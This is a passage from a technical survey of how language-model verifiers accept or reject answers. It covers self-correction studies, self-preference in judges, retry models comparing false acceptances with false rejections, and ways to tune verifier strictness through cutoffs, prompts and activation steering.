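Some of the best-known evidence suggests that models do not lean towards accepting their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to revise their reasoning without outside feedback. According to the summary in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), the models often could not correct themselves reliably and sometimes made their answers worse.

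Accuracy can fall after revision because the model rejected a right answer, which shows pessimism, or because it accepted the answer and then spoiled it while rewriting. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, separates these cases for five models that don't use extended reasoning. Self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized something correct, which is a false rejection. The same models also showed the opposite failure, repeating 56.1% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong.

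The loss was larger on easy questions (2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%). More of the initial answers to easy questions are right, so there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, and even a low e− can outweigh the corrections.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects in four open models. Each model chose one of four options and then received the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It could reply in a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) before giving its final answer. The table shows results for three of the models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

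| Model and maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, 256 tokens | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

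If we treat keeping an answer as accepting it, e− is the share of right answers the model abandons and e+ is the share of wrong answers it keeps. Some wrong answers change into other wrong answers, so e+ is at most 100% minus the share corrected. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, e− is 13.6% and e+ is at most 56.8%. Their sum is at most about 70%, so the model's changes to its answers were clearly better than random.

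With room to reason, the models corrected many more wrong answers, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. Lee also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. The same classifier helped predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, but when replies were long it did not improve on predictions made from the model's initial confidence alone. This suggests that a model with little room to reason has a general lean towards changing its answers, while a model that can finish its reasoning is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

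Whether a challenge improves accuracy depends on how many answers were right initially. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak. The challenge therefore raises accuracy only if a is below c/(c + k). On a set of school science questions, OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8% of its right answers and corrected 36.8% of its wrong ones, which puts its break-even point at 74.2%. It started at 76.6% and lost an estimated 1.2 points, which was within the margin of error. Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% on the same questions but abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and it gained 3.9 points.

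These experiments show that a challenge can make models abandon right answers, but not that models are pessimistic by default. Lee told the models that the answer was wrong, whereas the verifiers in the studies above received a neutral request for a verdict. Lee also ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off and tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to larger models that reason at length before answering.

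Models' lean towards accepting their own work is therefore common but not fixed. It appears in tasks involving medical images, mathematics and proofs, and in both small models and GPT-5, though it is much weaker in GPT-5. The restaurant auditors described earlier leaned towards rejecting, but they were checking another system's work rather than looking for a mistake they had just made in their own reasoning.

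### Do models favor their own text or repeat their own mistakes?

A model might accept its own errors because it accepts most errors, because it favours its own text, or because it repeats the same mistake when it checks. Jin and colleagues showed that general leniency is not the full explanation. Each of their six models judged 20,394 wrong answers written by all six, without being told which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each author's errors were accepted, the odds of acceptance were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the wrong answer was the verifier's own. With that increase, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

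A model that prefers its own text should also accept more of its own right answers. In a second experiment, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models accepted their own right answers more often by an average of 10.5 points, and their own wrong answers by 17.6 points. General favoritism could explain the 10.5 points common to both, but not the remaining 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). This remainder was 26 points for Gemma 4 and slightly negative for two of the other five models, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model.

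Other studies suggest that models' preference for their own text is weaker than it first appears. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that choose between two responses. When a judge picked its own inferior response, the researchers checked how often it would pick an equally inferior response by another model. On reading comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, compared with about 41% for other models' wrong answers. It judged unreliably on questions it couldn't answer, but did not favor itself. With this control, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance. Others remained significant, including Gemma 2 9B's 22.9-point preference for its own inferior responses to open-ended requests.

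In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. A program first confirmed that each draft broke an instruction, such as one to write everything in capitals, and that a small edit would fix it. Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of these valid edits when they had written the draft themselves and 20.4% when they had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to rule out a bias of less than about 13 points. The faults were also easy to confirm, so the result may not apply to long arguments where a checker is unsure.

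A model could accept more of its own wrong answers than another model's without preferring its own work, because it repeats its mistakes. Suppose a model checks a three-option question by solving it again and accepting whatever matches its new answer. It picks A, the right option, 20% of the time, B 70% and C 10%. It will accept about 63% of its own wrong answers, because most of them are B and it usually picks B again. If another model's wrong answers are split evenly between B and C, it will accept only 40% of them. It will also reject 80% of right answers. Zhou and colleagues say this kind of checking is why some verifiers did worse than a coin flip on hard reasoning questions with few options.

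Jin and colleagues tested directly whether models repeat their mistakes. They took 1,503 wrong answers and had the models that wrote them solve the questions again without seeing those answers. Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, and about 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. When the researchers accepted an answer if the new solution agreed with it, e+ rose to about 90%, higher than when the models judged their answers directly. Lu and colleagues found that different models accepted more of each other's wrong answers when their solutions were more similar.

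This is why the repair that Jin and colleagues propose, called MirageCheck, doesn't treat a second solution as a second opinion. It rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted, in three stages:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about the image that would distinguish them, such as which lung contains a shadow.
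2. In a fresh context, the model answers that narrower question from the image, without seeing either of the competing answers.
3. In another fresh context, the model sees this observation and the two answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports. If it chooses the rival, MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

Averaged over the six models, the false acceptance rate (e+) fell from 71.0% to 44.8%, while balanced accuracy rose from about 55% to 60%. (Another table in the paper gives a slightly larger improvement.) These figures imply that the false rejection rate (e−) rose from about 19% to 36%. The signal detection measure c moved from roughly −0.7 to −0.1 and d′ from 0.3 to 0.5, so the change was mostly a weaker lean towards accepting, with a smaller gain in discrimination.

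That gain depended on which acceptances MirageCheck withdrew, not just on how many. On one dataset, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%. The method takes a lot of compute, at about nine model calls per answer. It also did more to stop revisions from making answers worse than to correct errors. When models revised their answers over five rounds using ordinary verdicts, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%.

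The explanation with the most direct support is that models repeat their mistakes when they check their own work. But Jin and colleagues note that their experiments don't identify why models accept their own errors so readily, and answer style could still play a part. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing a verifier the same wrong answer in its own words and in another model's. If the verifier accepted both equally often, the repeated mistake would be enough to explain why it accepted them.

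## Which does more harm, accepting a wrong step or rejecting a right one?

If a model can retry without limit, accepting a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a right one, because the accepted error makes the answer wrong, while a false rejection only requires another attempt. When attempts are limited, false rejections can do more harm, because the model may run out of attempts before it reaches an answer. It also matters how harmful a wrong answer would be, since a model that runs out of attempts can at least report that it has no answer.

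### A model of retrying

Yu and colleagues analyze a problem that takes n steps. As long as every step so far is right, the model proposes a right next step with probability μ. It then checks the step and either moves on or tries again from the same point. If it accepts a wrong step, no later step can lead to the right answer. The error rates are the same at every point.

Each attempt then has three possible results:

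- The model proposes a right step and accepts it, with probability μ(1 − e−).
- It proposes a wrong step and accepts it, with probability (1 − μ)e+.
- It rejects the step, with probability α = μe− + (1 − μ)(1 − e+).

A rejection leaves the model where it was, so with unlimited attempts only the balance between the two kinds of acceptance matters. The probability that an accepted step is right is the precision of acceptance, with μ as the base rate:

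q = μ(1 − e−) / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+]

All n accepted steps must be right, so the model reaches the right answer with probability q^n. Without checking, the probability is μ^n.

Before the check, the odds that a step is right are μ/(1 − μ). Acceptance multiplies these odds by (1 − e−)/e+, so checking helps if this factor is above 1. This is the coin-flip condition from earlier, e+ + e− < 1, and it does not depend on μ or n.

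The two errors also affect the factor differently. As e+ approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and accuracy approaches 100% even if the verifier rejects most right steps. Lowering e− to zero raises the factor only to 1/e+.

But retries take compute. Each attempt ends in an acceptance with probability 1 − α, so a step takes 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, and the expected number of attempts in a correct solution is

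n / [μ(1 − e−) + (1 − μ)e+]

More false rejections make the solution longer, while more false acceptances make it shorter.

### Two mirrored verifiers

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. An optimistic verifier accepts 60% of wrong steps (e+) and rejects 5% of right ones (e−), while a pessimistic verifier has the two rates swapped. Both are equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones (d′ = 1.39), so they differ only in their bias toward accepting or rejecting steps (c = −0.95 for the optimistic verifier and +0.95 for the pessimistic one).

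| | No checking | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps accepted, e+ | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| Right steps rejected, e− | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds | 1 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Accepted steps that are right, q | 80% | 86.4% | 97.0% |
| Right answers with unlimited attempts | 10.7% | 23.1% | 73.5% |
| Expected attempts | 10 | 11.4 | 30.3 |

Accuracy is more than three times as high with the pessimistic verifier as with the optimistic one, but the pessimistic verifier needs 2.7 times as many attempts. The gap in accuracy widens on longer problems. With 30 steps, the model reaches the right answer 39.7% of the time with the pessimistic verifier and 1.2% with the optimistic one. Pessimism helps less when the model rarely makes mistakes. If 99% of its steps are right, ten-step accuracy is 90.4% without checking, 93.8% with the optimistic verifier and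 98.7% with the pessimistic one, which still needs 2.4 times as many attempts as the optimistic one.

Halving the optimistic verifier's false acceptance rate (e+) from 60% to 30% would roughly double accuracy, from 23.1% to 46.8%. Eliminating its false rejections would raise accuracy only to 24.7%.

Now suppose the model has a fixed number of attempts, and a run fails if it uses them all before accepting ten steps.

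| Attempts allowed | Right answers, optimistic | Right answers, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4% | below 0.01% |
| 15 | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 23.1% | 6.4% |
| 25 | 23.1% | 21.5% |
| 30 | 23.1% | 40.6% |
| 40 | 23.1% | 65.8% |
| Unlimited | 23.1% | 73.5% |

With 15 attempts, the success rate is about 23% with the optimistic verifier and 0.6% with the pessimistic one. The pessimistic verifier accepts only a third of all attempts, so it accepts about five steps on average, and the problem needs ten. Its success rate overtakes the optimistic verifier's at 26 attempts. With exactly ten attempts, both verifiers do worse than no checking, because a single rejection leaves too few steps to solve the problem.

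Yu and colleagues conclude that, with the limited compute available in practice, a high e− is worse than a high e+. In this example, that is true only up to a budget of 25 attempts, or 2.5 per step.

The answer also depends on what happens when the attempts run out. In the program that Yu and colleagues used for their experiments, a model that has used up its checked attempts finishes the problem without checking. With 15 checked attempts in the ten-step example, accuracy is then about 30% with the pessimistic verifier and 23% with the optimistic one, but the model makes about 20 attempts in total with the pessimistic verifier. If the total has to stay at 15, the model can stop checking as soon as it has no attempts to spare. Accuracy is then 23.0% with the optimistic verifier and 18.6% with the pessimistic one, which no longer fails almost every time.

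The pessimistic verifier can again be the better choice when the budget covers many runs. Suppose a trusted check on the final answer lets the model start over after a failure, and failed runs take as many attempts as successful ones. Finding one right answer then takes an average of 93 attempts without a verifier, 49 with the optimistic verifier and 41 with the pessimistic one.

### Going back after repeated rejections

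In the basic model, an accepted error is fatal because the model never returns to it. Yu and colleagues also analyze a variant that can go back, with m attempts allowed at each point. After m rejections, the model also rejects the step that led to that point and returns to the point before. If no attempts remain there, it goes back further.

Whether this helps depends on two rejection rates. The first, α, is the probability that the model rejects an attempt when all the earlier steps are right. The second, f, is the probability that it rejects an attempt after an error has slipped through. On long enough problems, going back is more accurate than only retrying exactly when two conditions hold:

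- f > α. Rejections must be more common after an error than before one. Otherwise, going back undoes right steps at least as readily as wrong ones.
- m > 1/(1 − α). The limit must exceed the average number of attempts that a step needs when nothing has gone wrong.

For the optimistic verifier in the example, α is 12%, so a limit of two attempts is enough. For the pessimistic one, α is 67%, so f must be above 67% and the limit must be at least four. The pessimistic verifier rejects so many steps even without an earlier mistake that a run of rejections is only weak evidence of one.

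If f is 80% and m is 4, Yu and colleagues' formulas give the optimistic verifier an accuracy of 63.6% on the ten-step problem, up from 23.1%. The pessimistic verifier's accuracy falls from 73.5% to 46.9%, even though both conditions hold. The conditions guarantee a gain only on long enough problems, here those with more than about 25 steps. On shorter problems, the pessimistic verifier loses more accuracy by giving up on right paths after four rejections than it gains by escaping wrong ones.

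An optimistic verifier can have a high f only if errors that are hard to spot at first become obvious later. This happens in Sudoku, where a wrong digit can lead to a visible contradiction on the board. In long multiplication, a wrong partial sum looks like any other number, and finding the mistake means redoing the earlier work. In the experiments with small networks, going back to earlier steps helped with Sudoku but not with multiplication.

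*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) makes a related case for returning to earlier steps. Its verifiers score partial solutions instead of accepting or rejecting single steps. In one example, the score is always one step late. It is useless for choosing the current step but can reveal that the previous one was a mistake, which helps only if the method can go back.

In another example, the verifier slightly overrates one of the acceptable choices at every step. The bias is negligible at any one step, but its effect on the output grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of steps, until the output is far from what it should be. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which randomly adds or erases steps, with the chances of each based on the verifier's scores and the model's probabilities. They prove that, for a broad class of verifier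 errors, its results do not get worse as solutions get longer.

### When retries are not independent

In the basic model, each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. But a run of rejections can mean the language model is stuck and may keep proposing wrong steps or rejecting right ones.

Suppose that at one of the ten steps, the model proposes a right step only 20% of the time and rejects 90% of the right steps it proposes, while e+ stays at 5%. It then needs about 17 attempts on average to accept a step, and the accepted step is wrong two times out of three. This one hard step lowers the pessimistic verifier's accuracy from 73.5% to 25.3%, even with unlimited attempts.

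False rejections therefore waste attempts and give the model more chances to propose and accept a wrong step. If the model rejects every right step at some point in its reasoning and can retry without limit, it will eventually accept a wrong one unless e+ is exactly zero.

Yu and colleagues derive a condition under which checking still helps when the chances get worse from one attempt to the next:

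e−/[k(1 − μ)] + e+ < 1

Here μ and e− are the values on the first attempt, and e+ is the highest value on any attempt. The number k describes how quickly the chance of proposing and accepting a right step can fall. If k is 0.8, this chance falls by at most 20% from one attempt to the next.

With k = 0.8, μ = 80% and e+ = 5%, checking is sure to help if e− is below about 15%, compared with 95% in the basic model. The stricter condition is sufficient but not necessary. Even when retries get no worse and k is 1, it requires e− to be below 19%, although checking then helps up to 95%. When retries do get worse, as in this example, the true limit is somewhere between about 15% and 95%.

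*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that repeated attempts at a problem can be far from independent, though it tests whole answers instead of steps. Llama 3 8B solved competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Gemma 7B tended to fail on the same ones.

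Verdicts aren't independent either. In another test, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. An average e+ therefore mixes some errors that a verifier would nearly always catch with others it would nearly always accept.

### What an error costs in other loops

The basic model overstates the harm of a false acceptance if the language model can detect and correct errors later. Suppose it corrected half of its accepted errors without extra computation. Accuracy on the ten-step problem would rise from 23.1% to 49.4% with the optimistic verifier, and from 73.5% to 85.8% with the pessimistic one. The pessimistic verifier would still lead, but by a smaller margin.

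The basic model can also understate the harm of a false rejection. If the language model revises rejected work instead of starting again, as in the olympiad pipeline, a false rejection can lead it to change a right answer to a wrong one. This happened often in the *MatSciBench* tests.

### The limits of resampling

The same arithmetic applies when a model samples whole answers until the verifier accepts one. Iyengar gives the probability of success on a single problem after N attempts:

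q × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here q is the precision of acceptance on that problem, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts any given attempt. The expression in brackets is the probability that it accepts at least one attempt. More attempts raise only this probability, so accuracy cannot exceed q.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this ceiling with short programs. Their verifier was the unit tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and they used much larger sets of tests to determine which programs were correct. Of the programs that passed the benchmarks' own tests, a larger share were wrong when they came from weaker models. Some models would therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they sampled.

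Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision of acceptance. Iyengar uses the same term for e+, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, and finds that it rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but the two studies measured different quantities and found opposite trends.

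Both trends can be real, because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch but much rarer. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of its programs right and has an e+ of 31%, while a weak model gets 10% right and has an e+ of 1.5%. If the tests never reject a right program, 3.3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 11.9% of the weak model's.

Stroebl and colleagues used tests that never reject a right answer, so their experiments cannot compare the two errors. They argue that false rejections are less of a problem because the model can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a right answer. They acknowledge that a verifier might reject every right answer to a problem, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

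*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested both errors in a setting where many problems share a budget averaging 16 attempts per problem. One method took the unsolved problems in turn, while another used a related model's past results to focus on the problems most likely to be solvable. With a perfect verifier and Pythia-1.4B, a weak model that got 1.3% of its attempts at MATH problems right, the second method solved 11.1 percentage points more of the problems than the first.

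When Bae made the verifier reject 20% of right answers, this advantage was 12.1 points. When the verifier instead accepted 5% of wrong answers, the advantage fell to 0.6 points. A problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts an answer to it, right or wrong, so most of the unsolvable problems soon left, and choosing how to divide attempts among the remaining problems made little difference.

These figures measure the advantage of one method over another, not the total number of problems solved, but they still show why a small e+ matters so much on hard problems. If only 1.3% of the attempts are right, an e+ of 5% produces nearly four wrong acceptances for every right one, even with no false rejections. The verifier's e+ has to be well below the model's success rate for most accepted answers to be right.

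### Budget and stakes

With few attempts, a low e+ does limited harm. Iyengar proves that false acceptances reduce the probability of success over N attempts by at most N × e+, so an e+ of 1% lowers it by at most five percentage points over five attempts. False rejections, by contrast, have their full effect on a single attempt, where an e− of 20% discards a fifth of the right answers.

Results from software engineering fit this pattern. Iyengar used an AI agent's existing attempts to fix real software problems and a language model verifier's estimates of whether each fix was correct. With one attempt per problem, submitting only the fixes that scored above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a sample of labeled problems to pick a cutoff, chose no verifier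 for one attempt, a lenient cutoff for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

That comparison treats a wrong fix as no worse than no fix. Stroebl and colleagues dropped this assumption. They gave each right program 1 point, subtracted a cost C for each wrong one, and gave 0 points if no program passed the tests. On this scale, submitting an accepted answer is worthwhile only if

q > C / (1 + C)

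If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, more than 80% of accepted programs must be right for the benefit to outweigh the harm. At that ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. The models solved the easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

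Penalizing wrong answers can also reverse the result of the mirrored example with 15 attempts. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and runs that have gone wrong finish as often as the others. The optimistic verifier gives a right answer 22.9% of the time and a wrong one about 76.5% of the time, so it averages −0.54. The pessimistic verifier almost never finishes, so its score is close to zero, which is no better than declining to answer but better than the optimistic verifier's score. With unlimited attempts, the pessimistic verifier scores above zero if the penalty C is below about 2.8, and the optimistic one only if C is below 0.3.

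A strict cutoff can do a lot of harm with real verifiers. Bae gave Llama 3.1 8B an average of two attempts at each hard mathematics problem, and used a separate model, trained to score reasoning steps, as the verifier.

| Verifier | Right answers rejected, e− | Problems solved | Problems with a wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Cutoff with e+ of about 5% | 46% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
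| Cutoff with e+ of about 1% | 85% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

The strict cutoff accepts 5.7 points fewer wrong answers than the lenient one, but also 9.1 points fewer right answers. It is worth using only if a wrong answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On hard science questions, strict cutoffs rejected 97–98% of right answers, which is close to the case that Stroebl and colleagues thought might not arise.

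False rejections are therefore the more harmful error when the model has only one or two attempts at each step or answer and a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. With more attempts, false acceptances become more harmful, especially in long solutions and on problems the model rarely gets right. False acceptances are also more harmful with few attempts if a wrong answer does much more harm than a right one does good, and it may then be best to leave the question unanswered.

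## Can the balance be moved without retraining the model?

A user can make a verifier stricter or more lenient without retraining it by changing its cutoff, its prompt, the examples in the prompt, the way it combines several verdicts, or its internal activations. Most of these changes only trade false acceptances for false rejections, or the reverse. The verifier gets better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when a method adds information, for example by combining checks that make different mistakes or by reading each part of a proof more closely.

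### Cutoffs

A model that answers "yes" or "no" also assigns a probability to each of these words. A user who can read the probabilities can turn them into a score:

score = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes-or-no verdict as a one-bit version of this score, which loses most of the information about how answers rank.

The best cutoff depends on what each error costs. Let c_FP be the cost of a false acceptance, c_FN the cost of a false rejection, and p the probability that the answer is right. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

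p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This has the same form as the earlier rule for submitting programs, so if a false acceptance is four times as harmful as a false rejection, the cutoff is again 80%. If the two are equally harmful, it is 50%. In a loop with retries, the best cutoff falls as the attempts run out, because false rejections then do more harm.

The rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which gives an equivalent rule, warns that token probabilities are usually miscalibrated, especially after reinforcement learning from human feedback. A cutoff of 80% accepts too many answers if the verifier is overconfident.

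Calibration can also fail when the questions change. Suppose answers that score 80% are right 80% of the time on a set where 75% of all answers are right. The odds that such an answer is right are 3 to 1 before the check and 4 to 1 after it, so the check multiplies them by 4/3. On a harder set where only 25% of answers are right, the same evidence raises the odds from 1/3 to 4/9, a probability of 31%. A user who kept the 80% cutoff without recalibrating would accept answers that are probably wrong.

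Some models' scores are also too extreme for changing the cutoff to have much effect. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of memory in long-running agents, the verifiers built on Gemma and Llama gave scores so close to 0 or 1 that the researchers did not tune a cutoff for them. In a sample of extreme cases, the median probability of the less likely verdict was about one in ten billion. Confidence stated in words has a similar problem, because models use only a few values. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation-checking tools, the best cutoff improved F1 by less than 0.35 points over the default for seven of eight tools.

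If the scores rank answers well but are miscalibrated, a user can choose the cutoff from labeled examples. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) does this for a cascade, a system that passes a question from one model to another when the first model's confidence is too low. The researchers ask the first model whether its answer is correct and read the probability of "yes". They try about 40 cutoffs on a training set, keep the one with the highest expected reward, and measure its performance on separate questions.

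*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses labeled examples to set an uncertainty threshold above which a judge gives no verdict. The method guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the judge's error rate on the cases it decides stays within a chosen limit. The remaining cases go to a web search, and then to a person if the search does not settle them. But the guarantee covers false acceptances and false rejections combined. If 95% of the answers in a set are right, a judge that accepted everything would meet a 5% limit while accepting every wrong answer (an e+ of 100%).

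A verifier can also use two cutoffs. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts answers above the upper cutoff, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to an oracle. This can reduce both false acceptances and false rejections, but only because the oracle supplies new information. The verifier also sends the oracle a small random share of the answers it accepted or rejected. Without these checks, a cutoff that is too lenient could keep letting wrong answers through undetected.

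### Prompts and examples

Prompts strongly affect how readily a model changes its answer. In an early measurement, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Confidence v.s. Critique*) asked models to revise their answers and defined two measures. The confidence level is the share of initially right answers that stay right after revision, and the critique score is the share of initially wrong answers that become right.

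The confidence level and critique score differ from 1 − e− and 1 − e+ because they measure the revised answer, not the verdict. If a model rejects a right answer and then arrives at it again, it has made a false rejection, but its confidence level doesn't fall. A model that rejects every wrong answer has an e+ of zero, but its critique score is also zero if it never finds the right answer.

Yang and colleagues tested three prompts on Llama3-8B-Instruct. In the baseline, they asked the question again. In the confidence prompt, they told the model that its answer was probably correct and asked it to refine the answer. In the critique prompt, they asked "Are you sure?" and told it to reconsider. The table shows the results for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and the averages over BoolQ, GSM8k (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge).

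| Prompt | Confidence level, average | Critique score, average | Confidence level, BoolQ | Critique score, BoolQ | d′, BoolQ | c, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 90.9% | 29.3% | 86.0% | 29.8% | 0.55 | −0.80 |
| Confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% | 96.1% | 8.9% | 0.42 | −1.55 |
| Critique | 67.8% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 62.3% | 0.43 | +0.10 |

(The critique prompt's score on MMLU appears in the paper as 26.0%, but the average and the reported change both imply 36.0%.)

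BoolQ allows lean and discrimination to be tested directly because it has only two possible answers. Changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so e− is 100% minus the confidence level and e+ is 100% minus the critique score. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, show that the prompts shifted the model's lean substantially. Discrimination was poor with all three, and slightly worse with the confidence and critique prompts than with the baseline.

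Asking the model again gives the highest accuracy on all three datasets when the two measures are weighted by the shares of initially right and wrong answers, as in the earlier experiment with challenges. On BoolQ, accuracy rises from 62.3% to 64.8% when the model is asked again and to 63.2% with the confidence prompt, but falls to 57.5% with the critique prompt.

The ranking can change if the model revises its answer many times. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the same group assumes that the confidence level (CL) and critique score (CS) stay the same in every round. Accuracy then approaches a limit that does not depend on where it started:

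limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Each round multiplies the gap to this limit by CL − CS. Over five rounds of asking again, the measured accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct followed the predicted curve closely. For BoolQ, the formula gives a limit of 68.0% for asking again, 69.5% for the confidence prompt and 57.8% for the critique prompt. The confidence prompt would overtake the baseline only after 12 rounds, more than the group tested.

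Models also differed when asked in the same way to answer again. On GSM8k, DeepSeek-7B kept 95.9% of its right answers but corrected only 5.6% of its wrong ones, while Llama3-8B kept 91.7% and corrected 44.9%. On BoolQ, DeepSeek-7B kept 98.8% of its right answers and 98.8% of its wrong ones, so it was no better than chance at choosing which answers to keep. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 75.7% of its right answers and 41.2% of its wrong ones, so it was less inclined to keep its answers and much better at telling right from wrong. Models from the same family tended to behave alike. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models' training data is responsible, but did not test this.

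Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B-Instruct four worked examples, in which a model either kept a right answer or corrected a wrong one. When more of the four showed a model keeping its answer, the confidence level rose and the critique score fell. With two of each kind, the model behaved much as it did with no examples. It may use the mix to estimate how many answers are wrong, in which case the examples would change its cutoff without helping it find errors.

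### Newer tests of prompts

In recent tests, a prompt's effect varied by model. Mazaheri and Mazaheri instructed models to be as lenient as possible when checking mathematical solutions. The share of correct solutions that Ministral-3-14B rejected fell by 13.9 percentage points, from about 69%. It fell by 4.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B and by 1.8 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, though the 1.8-point drop could be due to chance. An instruction to be strict raised the 35B model's rate by 12.3 points, so this model was easier to make stricter than more lenient. Two Gemma models responded to neither instruction.

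Some prompts also made discrimination worse. Mazaheri and Mazaheri told models that they, or another model, would later have to repair the solution. For the Qwen models, every statistically significant change in d′ this produced was a decrease.

Making a verifier more lenient or stricter can still help if it starts far from neutral. Including an earlier exchange of checking and repair in the context made verifiers more lenient and raised balanced accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and wording, significantly in six. Ministral had been rejecting about 69% of right solutions while catching 97% of wrong ones, so greater leniency could remove many false rejections. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of its false rejections and found that 41 were simply mistaken.

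Asking for a more critical check sometimes improves discrimination. In their work on verifier strictness, Zhou and colleagues compared a basic prompt with a more critical one on ProcessBench. The table shows averages over the benchmark's four sets of problems. The verifier got credit for a wrong solution only if it identified the first wrong step, so the first column is not 1 − e+.

| Verifier | Prompt | First error located | Right solutions accepted |
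|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Basic | 12.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical | 16.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 55.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical | 60.6% | 83.2% |

The smaller model gained four points on wrong solutions but lost 25 on right ones. The larger model improved slightly on both, perhaps because it could follow the instruction by checking more carefully, while the smaller one mostly objected more often. However, Zhou and colleagues found that critical prompts written for one benchmark did not work well on another.

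### Steering activations

Zhou and colleagues also changed verifiers' strictness by modifying their activations. They collected a verifier's activations just before paragraphs in which it correctly rejected a wrong step, and just before paragraphs in which it accepted one. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction. Adding this direction to the activations at each paragraph break makes the verifier stricter, and adding a similar direction makes it more lenient. At the most effective settings, the strict direction removed a third of the cases in which Qwen3-8B accepted a flawed solution as fully correct, and the lenient direction removed 56.5% of its false rejections.

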